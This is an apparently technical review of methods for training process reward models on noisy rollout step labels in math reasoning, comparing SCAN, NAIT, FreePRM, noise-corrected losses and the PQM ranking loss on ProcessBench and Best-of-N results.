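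The PRM also did better on calculation errors than on conceptual or logical ones. In a set of 60 ProcessBench samples that Ding and colleagues sorted by error type, 20 of each, it handled 15 of the calculation errors correctly, 10 of the conceptual errors and 9 of the logical errors. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense for labels based on final answers, because a wrong number usually leads to a wrong answer, while an unjustified inference may not.

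SCAN-Pro performs poorly outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, reports F1 scores for it of 13.1 on deductive problems, 12.7 on inductive ones and 8.6 on a mixed set. On the mixed set, it accepted 90.5% of the correct solutions but located only 4.5% of the errors, while on the inductive set it rejected 92% of the correct solutions. Qwen's 7B PRM scored between 22 and 34 on the same three sets, so the stronger labels helped there too, although neither PRM is reliable on these problems.

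### How much of the score comes from denoising?

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues report an improvement of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower score comes from prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a judge before any PRM training, so the improvement includes the gain from PRM training itself. Zhang and colleagues reached 40.2 by training the same model on uncorrected rollout labels, though they used several million solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports 30.4 for an uncorrected baseline trained on 128,000 solutions, which is closer to the size of SCAN-Base. These figures suggest that SCAN-Base gains between 17 and 26 points over uncorrected labels, but the studies used different problems and solutions.

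The cleanest published comparison uses a judge in both conditions. Ding and colleagues filtered two sets of rollout labels by consensus with QwQ-32B, one set with SCAN's denoising and one without, and trained a PRM on 100,000 examples from each. The PRM trained without denoising scored 52.5, and the one trained with it scored 60.8. Since the judge and the amount of data were the same, the main difference was how the rollouts were treated, so 8.3 points is the best estimate of what the whole procedure adds. The gain could be larger without a judge, because the judge would already have removed some of the errors that denoising removes.

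SCAN-Base alone, with no judge, scored 56.8, which is also higher than the 52.5 from uncorrected labels filtered by QwQ-32B. Both scores are far below the 75.0 that Duan and colleagues reached on different data, using QwQ-32B as the judge and no rollouts.

Ding and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, but show these results only in plots. Without denoising, the PRM soon began to overfit, while SCAN's PRM kept improving with more training. Using soft targets near the error and dividing by self-confidence each improved both the ProcessBench and Best-of-8 results. A tolerance distance of 2 worked better than 0, which makes every label hard, or the full length of the solution, which makes every label soft. They compared these distances on the same tests they used for the final results, so the advantage of 2 may be slightly inflated.

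Another ablation used 128 solutions per problem instead of 64 to estimate self-confidence, with the training set fixed at 30,000 examples. Scores on both evaluations improved substantially. This is surprising, because at a self-confidence of 0.75 the standard error falls only from 0.054 to 0.038. The larger pool may have helped in some other way, such as by including more varied wrong solutions.

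On ProcessBench, where the true error locations are known, the share of noisy samples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the 7B Qwen model. Most of this reduction probably comes from leaving out low-confidence problems, since neither the division nor the soft targets change the step where rollouts first fail. That would also explain why Qwen, the stronger completer, ended up with more noise, since its late detections occur mainly on high-confidence problems, which SCAN keeps.

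### Cost and choice of problems

Generating the full SCAN-Pro dataset took 374.5 GPU hours, or about 47 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. SCAN-Base took 174.4 of those hours. The abstract reports that SCAN uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labeling, but the paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The figure is plausible because a 1.5B completer needs roughly a fifth of the compute of a 7B one for each token, and SCAN saves more by skipping solutions with correct answers and stopping at the first failed step.

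Sampling the solutions also takes a lot of compute. SCAN-Base combines four sampling runs, two with 64 solutions per problem and two with 128. If each run covered all 7,500 problems, the model generated about 2.9 million solutions to produce 101,000 training examples. The saving is therefore greatest for developers who have already sampled many solutions for another purpose, such as reinforcement learning.

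Adding GSM8K improved the PRM somewhat, but its problems are so easy that the model made few errors, and collecting enough wrong solutions took more compute than on MATH. Adding synthetic problems from the NuminaMath collection made the PRM significantly worse. Ding and colleagues suspect the cause is unsolvable problems and wrong reference answers. SCAN should exclude many of these problems, because self-confidence is low when the completer rarely matches the reference answer. But if the completer makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the reference, the wrong answer counts as right and self-confidence is high, so SCAN doesn't exclude the problem.

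### An independent re-run

The gain was much smaller when another team applied SCAN to other data. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an older 7B completer and problems from *Math-Shepherd* to compare PRMs trained on SCAN's labels with PRMs trained on plain rollout labels.

| Starting model for the PRM | Plain rollout labels | SCAN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 27.8 | 29.1 | 1.3 |
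| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8 | 25.9 | 4.1 |

The Qwen result is nearly 28 points below SCAN-Base, which started from the same model, so the solutions and the completer evidently matter a lot. An older completer has high self-confidence mostly on easy problems, which leaves SCAN little useful data from harder ones. With the Qwen model, SCAN raised scores on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench but lowered the score on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, from 8.1 to 6.8. Jia and colleagues were also testing their own method, so they had less reason to tune SCAN for the new setting.

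Their method discards the step labels and trains only on whether each solution's final answer is right. At every step, the PRM estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, with more weight on the higher ones. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give a combined prediction of 0.54, compared with a plain average of 0.40. Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer is right, so the step with the highest estimate receives the largest correction.

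With the same 7B starting model and *Math-Shepherd* solutions, this method scored 40.2, about 11 points above SCAN. The team chose the weighting on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gave the method some advantage there, but it also beat SCAN by 5 to 13 points on the other three parts. When the only available completer is weak, ignoring its rollouts may therefore work better than correcting them.

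## Can a reward model find and fix wrong labels while it trains?

A PRM can correct some wrong labels while it trains, mainly those that mark a flawed step as correct. In the main test, a PRM repeatedly replaced labels that conflicted with its predictions, and its ProcessBench score rose from 44.3 to 57.4, after a small judge had removed some of the errors. It still rejected about 40% of the correct olympiad solutions, so it seems to have kept the rollouts' bias against hard problems. Another method gives every step the final answer's label and has the PRM set aside doubtful steps. It scored 53.0 without rollouts or a judge. Losses that correct for known error rates have a firmer mathematical basis, but nobody seems to have tried them on step labels.

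### The two stages of NAIT

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (January 2026) presents Noise-Aware Iterative Training (NAIT). The method starts from ordinary rollout labels and revises them first with a judge and then with the PRM itself.

1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes eight rollouts from each step of 128,000 solutions, about a million steps in all.
2. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each rollout that reached the right answer. If the rollout succeeded only by correcting the step it started from, it counts as a failure for that step.
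3. The step gets a hard label of 1 if any success remains, and 0 otherwise.
4. A PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B trains on these labels with cross-entropy for one pass through the data.
5. The PRM scores every training step. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score becomes the new label.
6. The PRM trains on the revised labels. Steps 5 and 6 run three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

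Step 3 of the first ticket solution computes 50 − 10 = 30. Three of its eight rollouts reached 80, all by changing the 30 to 40. The label drops from 1 to 0 only if the judge notices all three corrections, and it might miss one if the rollout continued from 40 without comment. A judge that notices each correction 80% of the time would catch all three only 51% of the time.

The second stage gives this label another chance. The scores here are invented.

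| Round | Threshold | Label before | PRM's score | Difference | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Once the label equals the PRM's score, training on that step no longer raises the score. The score can then fall further because similar mistakes elsewhere in the data are labeled 0.

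As the thresholds shrink, the PRM has more influence over the labels. In the first round, a label of 1 is kept if the PRM scores the step at 0.7 or higher. After the last round, every label is within 0.1 of the score the PRM had just given the step, so an original hard label remains only where that score nearly matched it.

### How accurate are the filtered labels?

The team compared the first-stage labels with human labels from PRM800K. F1 here is the standard score for yes-or-no labels, not the ProcessBench score. F1 improved most with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, from 0.521 to 0.685. With the completer that produced the training labels, F1 rose less, from 0.671 to 0.729, and accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

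The filter also introduced errors. It can only change a label from 1 to 0, and the published figures are consistent with this only if F1 measures how well the labels identify flawed steps. If so, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that the filter changed about 11% of the training completer's labels, and that only about 60% of those changes were correct. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the filter as high-precision.

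One reason may be the judge's prompt, which asks whether the step is correct and not only whether the rollout later fixed it. The judge can therefore reject a sound step that it misinterprets, and part of the gain comes from ordinary judging. But a rollout that corrects an error shows where the error is, which gives this judge an advantage over one that sees only the solution. A 14-billion-parameter judge produced almost the same F1 on the training completer's labels (0.730), so detecting a correction may not require a strong model.

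Gathering this extra evidence takes a lot of compute. A million steps with eight rollouts each could require up to eight million readings, while a judge that checked each solution once would need 128,000.

After filtering, nearly a third of the labels still disagreed with the human ones. This matters because the second stage assumes that most labels are right, and so treats a strong disagreement between the model's prediction and a label as a sign that the label is wrong. The training solutions may have been easier to label than those in PRM800K, but the paper's claim that the filtered data is low in noise looks optimistic.

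### ProcessBench results

The team trained three PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| After the judge's filter | 67.6 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| After the PRM's own revisions | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |

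The final PRM can't simply have copied its judge, because it scores far higher than the 32.6 the judge gets when evaluating ProcessBench solutions directly. However, the 27-point total gain is measured from a weak baseline. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on raw rollout labels scored 40.1, though with more data and a different starting model. SCAN, which needs no judge, reached 56.8 with 101,000 examples.

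The paper's text gives the final Omni-MATH score as 57.4, but its main table gives 42.8. The table is almost certainly right, because its two accuracies for Omni-MATH give an F1 of 43.0, and 57.4 is the average over all four sets. The F1 scores in the table's middle row are also lower than the accuracies imply. Recalculating F1 for all three rows gives averages of 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7, so the filter probably added about 16 points and the PRM's revisions about 11.

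The paper says its training problems come from the "training splits" of GSM8K, MATH-500 and PRM800K, but MATH-500 is normally a test set of 500 problems with no training split. If the training data included those problems, the MATH scores may be inflated. The comparison among the three PRMs would still be fair, since all of them used the same problems. F1 also more than doubled on the two olympiad-level sets.

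Qwen's released 7B PRM still scored higher, at 73.5, and the team attributes the gap largely to the amount of data. F1 was indeed still rising as the training set grew from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions. But Qwen also used a judge ten times as large, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the judge.

### Does the PRM confirm its own mistakes?

A model that trains on its own predictions can become more confident in its errors. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls this confirmation bias. In NAIT, the danger is greatest for systematic errors. If the completer usually fails after a certain kind of valid algebra step, the PRM learns to give such steps low scores. When such a step happens to have a correct label of 1, the PRM replaces that label with a low score.

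F1 rose in every round, from 64.3 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 48.5 to 64.6 on MATH over the three revisions, with smaller gains toward the end. The team concludes that the early rounds corrected most of the recoverable errors, but the gains would also shrink if the PRM were becoming fixed in its own predictions. The starting scores are three to four points below those in the middle row of the table, although both should describe a PRM trained on the filtered hard labels, so small differences between rounds mean little.

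Each round also adds another pass through the data. The team didn't train a PRM for as many passes on unchanged labels, a control that would settle whether extra training alone explains the result. It probably doesn't, because Ding and colleagues found that a PRM soon overfits uncorrected rollout labels.

Separating F1 into its two accuracies is more revealing. The table compares the PRM before and after its own revisions.

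| Test set | Errors located, before | Errors located, after | Correct solutions accepted, before | Correct solutions accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.5 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| MATH | 41.9 | 55.2 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.5 | 35.8 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 20.8 | 32.9 | 55.7 | 61.9 |

The second stage was meant to repair under-estimation in particular, since the judge had already dealt with over-estimation, but the PRM seems to have corrected mostly the labels of flawed steps that the judge missed. The share of errors located rose by 10 to 13 points on all four sets, while acceptance of correct solutions barely changed on three of them. Repairing under-estimation should have raised acceptance much more. One likely reason for the difference is that a calculation error looks similar on easy and hard problems, so a PRM can learn to recognize it from correctly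 labeled examples. Under-estimation is concentrated on hard problems, where few labels contradict it.

A smaller PRM with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to reinforcing its own mistakes. Its average F1 rose from 32.4 to 39.0 in the second stage, but its F1 on OlympiadBench fell from 22.8 to 21.4, with drops in both of the accuracies that F1 combines.

A more aggressive form of self-labeling did worse at choosing answers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, one baseline PRM trained on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and on its own confident predictions for other solutions. Its average Best-of-N accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 69.1% for human labels alone and 64.4% for a single attempt. For four of the six models that wrote the solutions, it was within 0.2 points of a single attempt, suggesting that its scores hardly distinguished one finished solution from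 another. However, the self-labeled PRM won 11 of 12 comparisons when the PRMs guided a search by ranking unfinished solutions. NAIT is less prone to this failure because it starts with a rollout label for every step and overrides it only when the PRM disagrees.

As a remedy, the 2019 paper suggests including a minimum number of trusted labels in every training batch. This would suit NAIT, and PRM800K could supply the labels. The team could also test for confirmation bias by comparing the revised labels with human ones after each round, as it did for the judge's filter.

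### Copying labels from the final answer

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, without using rollouts or a judge. All five steps of the first ticket solution get a 0, including the two correct ones.

A copied label is in effect a rollout estimate based on one rollout, the rest of the solution. Over many solutions that begin with "25% of 40 is 10", the average of the copied labels is the share of those solutions that reach 80. Individual labels are very noisy, though, and a PRM can memorize them.

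To reduce the damage, the PRM outputs three probabilities that sum to 1: right (R), wrong (W) and a buffer (B) for doubtful steps. The loss for one step with copied label y is

loss = −α[y log(R + zB) + (1 − y) log(W + zB)],

where z is 0 or 1 and α is the step's weight. When z is 1, the buffer counts toward whichever label the step has. Suppose the PRM gives the correct first step of the ticket solution R = 0.6, W = 0.1 and B = 0.3. Its copied label is 0. Without the buffer, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30. With the buffer, it is −log 0.4 = 0.92, so the wrong label does less harm.

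If z were always 1, the PRM could put all its probability in the buffer and get a perfect loss without learning anything. Sun and colleagues therefore draw z at random for each step, setting it to 1 with probability B. When z is 0, probability in the buffer doesn't reduce the loss, so training shifts it out. Their proof that this prevents collapse has a sign error, because the negative gradient they derive would make training enlarge the buffer. The random draw can still work in practice, but its effect weakens as B approaches 1 and draws of 0 become rare.

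The last step gets extra weight and no buffer, since its copied label is usually right. The extra weight was the most important part of the method. On a fifth of the data, a version with neither the random draw nor the extra weight scored 28.5 on ProcessBench. The random draw raised this to 34.3, and tripling the last step's weight raised it to 49.1. But a weight of 5 gave only 35.9. More data also had erratic effects, with scores of 41.7 on two-fifths of the data and 53.0 on all of it. These swings suggest the result depends on careful tuning, luck or both.

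The full PRM used the problems and solutions from *Math-Shepherd* but ignored their step labels. It scored 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on those labels and 56.5 for one trained on human labels. Part of the 24-point lead probably comes from the score threshold. Sun and colleagues found that F1 peaked when they flagged any step whose probability of being right was below 0.9, and they appear to have chosen this value on ProcessBench itself. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels was far too lenient, so a stricter threshold might have greatly improved its score too.

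Copied labels can work well for choosing answers without a buffer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* includes a baseline that copies the outcome to every step, using answers that a judge had screened. It averaged 73.9% on Best-of-N, almost level with Qwen's 7B PRM at 74.1%. This makes sense because copied labels train a model to predict the final answer.

### The buffer in a smaller scorer

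In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a scorer with the same three outputs and only 0.6 billion parameters. Its input is the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the solution, instead of the text. They trained it on about 134,000 solutions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, and scored each solution by averaging the probability of "right" across its steps.

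With 32 attempts per problem, the scorer averaged 58.8% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 54.2% for majority voting and 52.3% for Qwen's 7B PRM. Its lead over majority voting is 13 of 260 problems. A version with two outputs and ordinary cross-entropy did worse, which is the most direct evidence that the buffer helps. However, that comparison appears only in a plot, and it tests how well the models select answers, not how well they find errors.

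Yu and colleagues left out both the random draw and the extra weight on the last step, yet the scorer was still useful. A large buffer may hurt answer selection less than it hurts ProcessBench results. If the buffer takes 95% of the probability at every step, the probabilities left for "right" can still rank solutions, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag every step because none of them exceeds 5%.

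A later method uses no copied step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model reasons in writing, marks each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that last prediction. The step marks should improve if checking steps helps the model predict the outcome, although the reward doesn't directly penalize a wrong mark.

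### Losses that correct for error rates

If the rates of wrong labels are known, a loss can cancel their average effect without changing any labels. Let a again be the rate at which flawed steps get a 1, and b the rate at which sound steps get a 0. Let L1 and L0 be the ordinary losses for labels of 1 and 0. The corrected losses are

for a label of 1: [(1 − a)L1 − bL0] / (1 − a − b)

for a label of 0: [(1 − b)L0 − aL1] / (1 − a − b).

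With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.33L1 − 0.33L0 for a label of 1 and 3L0 − 2L1 for a label of 0. A sound step is labeled 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in 10%, so its corrected loss averages L1, and a flawed step's averages L0. On average, training therefore has the same target as it would with perfect labels, but the large weights make single examples much noisier.

The correction can backfire if the rates are wrong. Suppose a team applies these weights to a problem that is hard for the completer, where the true rates are a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. A sound step gets a 1 only 60% of the time, and its corrected loss averages exactly L0, so the correction would train the PRM to reject every sound step on that problem.

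*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore estimates separate error rates for each example. It works on feedback about whole responses, such as whether an answer is helpful, and needs a small set of clean labels. A small network predicts the two error rates for each noisy example and uses them to estimate its true label. The method then uses optimal transport to match the noisy examples to the clean ones with the smallest total mismatch, where a pair's mismatch is larger if the responses or labels differ. Training the network to reduce this total makes the estimated labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses.

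The team tested this on three public datasets, with 5% of the labels clean and artificial errors added to the rest. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
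| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain comes from estimating an error rate for each example, which fits the calculation above. But the artificial errors suit the method, because Pan and colleagues flipped each label at random, with a probability that depended on the response. Errors in rollout labels are systematic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also warns that error-rate estimates can be brittle in reward modeling.

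*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids estimating the rates by using losses for which the penalties for a score and its negative always add up to the same number. In theory, the best reward model is then the same with noisy labels as with clean ones. However, the proof relies on comparisons between two responses, where swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score difference, and a label on a single step has no equivalent swap.

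No one seems to have published an experiment that applies a loss corrected for estimated error rates to step labels. The closest work on steps uses noise estimates differently. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* analyzes how flipped labels affect training and shows that, in a simplified model with a flip rate of 25%, the average squared size of a step's gradient no longer depends on how ambiguous the step is. Chan and colleagues leave chosen groups of steps out of the loss instead of correcting it.

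Mathematics would be a good domain for testing the correction, because PRM800K can supply the clean labels. A simple version could estimate a and b separately for problems that the completer solves often, sometimes or rarely. The competing methods should also use these clean labels, because training on them alone can produce a fairly good PRM.

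## Does a ranking loss tolerate wrong labels?

A ranking loss can ignore unreliable distinctions among the steps after the first error, but it still depends on where the labels place that error. The best-known example is the Process Q-value Model (PQM) from October 2024, trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels. Its most favorable test showed accuracy on competition problems rising from 39.8% to 51.4%. A 2025 comparison on the same labels found that the ranking loss typically gained only two to three points over cross-entropy and almost nothing over squared error, and was worse at locating errors. No one seems to have trained a ranking loss on step labels with a controlled share of wrong labels, so it isn't clear that the gain comes from tolerating noise.

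### The order that PQM learns

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, start from the quantity that rollouts estimate, the chance p that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They define the Q-value of a step as the log-odds of that chance:

Q = log(p / (1 − p)).

A 50% chance gives a Q-value of 0, an 88% chance about 2, and a 5% chance about −3. PQM trains on hard labels and on the order that Q-values should have within one solution, not on measured Q-values.

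The order follows from an assumption about an ideal policy, a language model that solves problems as well as possible. After a correct partial solution, this model is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. It also reaches the right answer more often from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one.

When an earlier and a later step are both correct, the later one has the higher Q-value because the solution has fewer remaining chances to go wrong. Let u be the chance of success if the solution is correct at the later step, and v the chance if it has gone wrong by then. Let g be the chance that a solution correct at the earlier step stays correct until the later one. The chance of success from the earlier step is then gu + (1 − g)v, which is lower than u by (1 − g)(u − v).

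For two wrong steps, let h be the chance that the model repairs the solution between them. Let u be the chance of success after a repair and v the chance of success from the later wrong step, with u > v. The chance of success from the earlier step is hu + (1 − h)v, which exceeds v by h(u − v). The later wrong step therefore has the lower Q-value.

With u = 0.9, v = 0.1, g = 0.95 and h = 0.05, the chance of success rises from 0.86 to 0.90 along the correct steps and falls from 0.14 to 0.10 along the wrong ones. Before the first step, the chance is also close to u, because an ideal policy rarely makes a mistake. The full order is

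last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ starting point < first correct step < … < last correct step.

The proof assumes that all correct partial solutions of the same length are equally likely to succeed. In practice, a correct step can commit the solution to a difficult route and lower its chance of success, so the order is better understood as a tendency that may not hold for every solution.

Li and Li checked the tendency with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They took 256 solutions, half of them correct, and sampled 32 continuations from each step. Success rates were generally above 50% for correct steps and below 15% for wrong ones. They rose from one correct step to the next and mostly fell from one wrong step to the next. The wide gap between correct and wrong steps is the most useful result, because noise can easily hide the smaller differences within each group.

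### The loss and its margin

PQM's loss is based on the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way to turn scores into a ranking. In that model, the chance that an item comes first is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose a solution has n correct steps with scores Q1 to Qn, and let Q0 = 0 stand for the starting point. The practical loss is

loss = −(1/n) × the sum, for i = 0 to n, of log[exp(Qi) / (Si + W)],

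where

Si = exp(Q0) + … + exp(Qi)

W = the sum of exp(Q + margin) over all the wrong steps.

The loss compares each correct step's score with the scores of the starting point, the correct steps before it and all the wrong steps. It adds a margin to every wrong step's score, so the loss is small only when the correct step scores well above the wrong ones.

Suppose two correct steps score 1 and 2, one wrong step scores −3, and the margin is 4. The head start raises the wrong step to 1, and exp(1) = 2.72. The three terms are

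starting point: −log[1 / (1 + 2.72)] = 1.31

step 1: −log[2.72 / (1 + 2.72 + 2.72)] = 0.86

step 2: −log[7.39 / (1 + 2.72 + 7.39 + 2.72)] = 0.63.

The terms add up to 2.80, and dividing by the two correct steps gives a loss of 1.40. The scores are already in the right order, but the gap isn't yet wide enough. The wrong step would have to score below −4 for its score plus the margin of 4 to fall below zero.

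### What one wrong label does

If the labels mark step 2 as wrong although it is sound, its head start raises its score from 2 to 6, and the loss increases to 11.03. If the labels instead mark the flawed step 3 as correct, the loss is 2.04. The table shows the loss and the direction in which training pushes each score, calculated from the gradient.

| Labels | Loss | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
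| All right | 1.40 | up 0.19 | up 0.23 | down 0.67 |
| Sound step 2 marked wrong | 11.03 | up 0.99 | down 1.98 | down 0.01 |
| Flawed step 3 marked correct | 2.04 | down 0.07 | down 0.11 | up 0.33 |

One wrong label changes the training signal for all three steps. If step 2 is correct but labeled incorrect, the ranking loss concentrates on it because it has the highest score among the steps labeled incorrect. Step 3, which is actually incorrect, gets almost no correction. Under cross-entropy, the same mistake would reverse the gradient on step 2's score and leave the gradients on the other two scores unchanged.

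Labels that place the first error too late cause a different problem. In the first ticket solution, the rollouts mark the flawed step 3 as correct and place the first error at step 4. Cross-entropy then trains the PRM to give step 3 a high score. PQM trains it to give step 3 the highest score in the solution, because step 3 is the last step marked correct.

### Unchecked steps and misplaced errors

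*Math-Shepherd*'s labels can be wrong after the first error because the usual procedure marks every later step incorrect without checking it. They can also misplace the first error. PQM's practical loss partly addresses the unchecked steps but does not address a misplaced first error.

Under the theorem, the loss would also rank the wrong steps, each below the one before it. Li and Li tested this version but left that ranking out of their practical loss because of the unchecked labels. In the ticket solution, the practical loss doesn't depend on whether step 5 scores below step 4. It still requires both to score far below the steps marked correct, so it partly depends on the unchecked labels.

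The loss cannot detect a misplaced first error. If a weak completer fails after a sound opening step, the labels mark the whole solution wrong. The loss can then compare the steps only with the starting point, which pushes every step's score below zero. PQM therefore inherits the rollouts' bias against problems that are hard for the completer.

### Results on *Math-Shepherd* labels

Li and Li trained PRMs from DeepSeekMath-7B on *Math-Shepherd*'s data and changed only the loss. For each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the PRM ranked 128 solutions by their lowest step score and chose the top one. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers.

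| Model that wrote the solutions | Single attempt | Cross-entropy | PQM, margin 2 | PQM, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

PQM's largest gain was 11.6 points, on Llama's solutions. On solutions from the two weaker models, it gained 2 to 3 points with a margin of 4 but lost 1 to 2 points with a margin of 2. The best margin differed between models, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing it.

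Part of the large gain comes from a decline in the cross-entropy baseline. With 8 of Llama's solutions to choose from, cross-entropy reached 43.6% and PQM, with a margin of 2, reached 47.6%. With 128 solutions, cross-entropy fell to 39.8%, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the PRM overrates. PQM kept improving, which helps anyone who samples many solutions.

The results on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, were more consistent. PQM beat cross-entropy by 3.4 to 4.3 points on solutions from the weaker models and by 1.2 to 1.6 points on Llama's. PQM also helped when the PRM guided a beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each stage. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 26.4% to 31.6% with one language model and from 24.2% to 29.2% with another.

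The ranking loss didn't make up for a lack of data. With half of the training set, PRMs trained with either loss chose worse answers from 128 solutions than a single attempt would give. With three-quarters of the training set, PQM scored 4 to 7 points higher than cross-entropy.

### Which part of the loss matters?

Li and Li then varied the margin and tested the version of the loss that also ranks the wrong steps ("all ranked"). They trained on the 390,000 solutions shorter than 512 tokens. These are the MATH500 results with 128 solutions.

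| Margin | Mistral, practical | Mistral, all ranked | MuggleMath, practical | MuggleMath, all ranked | Llama, practical | Llama, all ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 26.2 | 46.6 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 32.6 | 46.0 | 37.4 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

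Leaving the wrong steps unranked improved 14 of the 15 results, by about 4 points on average. Li and Li attribute this to noise in the unchecked labels. That is plausible, but the two versions also average over different numbers of steps, so they weight the same solution differently. In beam search, the two versions stayed within 2 points of each other at every margin.

A third version kept only the first wrong step and dropped the later ones. At a margin of 4, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.8% on Mistral's solutions but rose from 37.4% to 38.6% on MuggleMath's and from 48.2% to 49.8% on Llama's. The later, unchecked steps seem to carry some useful information, at least for some solutions. This makes sense, since most steps that build on an error lead to a wrong answer.

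The margin matters at least as much as the choice of steps. Without it, the ranking loss did worse than the cross-entropy PRM in the main test on solutions from both weaker models (36.4% against 42.0%, and 28.0% against 37.0%), though that PRM had slightly more training data. Most of PQM's benefit on those solutions seems to come from forcing a wide gap between the scores of correct and wrong steps, which is close to what a classifier does and relies on the hard labels being right.

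### A later comparison of three losses

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), a separate team from Qwen's, provide a useful check on PQM in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. They proposed a PRM that reads each solution both forward and backward. As baselines, they trained ordinary forward-reading PRMs with cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's loss at a margin of 4. They used *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and the sets of 128 solutions that Li and Li had released.

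The large gain on Llama's solutions nearly disappeared in a later team's experiments. With a DeepSeekMath-7B PRM and pools of 8 to 128 solutions, PQM's loss averaged 40.6% on MATH500 and cross-entropy averaged 40.2%, compared with 47.8% and 41.8% in Li and Li's experiments. The later team used different training settings, including a learning rate fifteen times the one Li and Li list for their ablations. Better tuning might recover more of the gain, but a gain that depends so much on tuning is weak evidence of robustness.

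The later study did find a smaller, more consistent benefit. In the table below, the Best-of-N columns show the study's baseline results averaged over three starting models, three sources of solutions and five pool sizes. The ProcessBench column covers only a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Loss | MATH500 | GSM-Plus | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.7 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| Squared error | 32.2 | 56.4 | 21.3 |
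| Ranking, margin 4 | 32.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |

The ranking loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of 18 Best-of-N comparisons, but squared error did almost as well, and with the 7B starting model it beat the ranking loss in five of six comparisons. Squared error doesn't compare steps with one another, so such comparisons can't explain the benefit the two losses share. The benefit may come from avoiding cross-entropy's heavy penalty when the model confidently disagrees with a label, since the label is sometimes wrong. However, in Li and Li's experiments, squared error did worse than cross-entropy on all three sources of MATH500 solutions when there were 128 solutions to choose from, so its advantage may also depend on the training settings.

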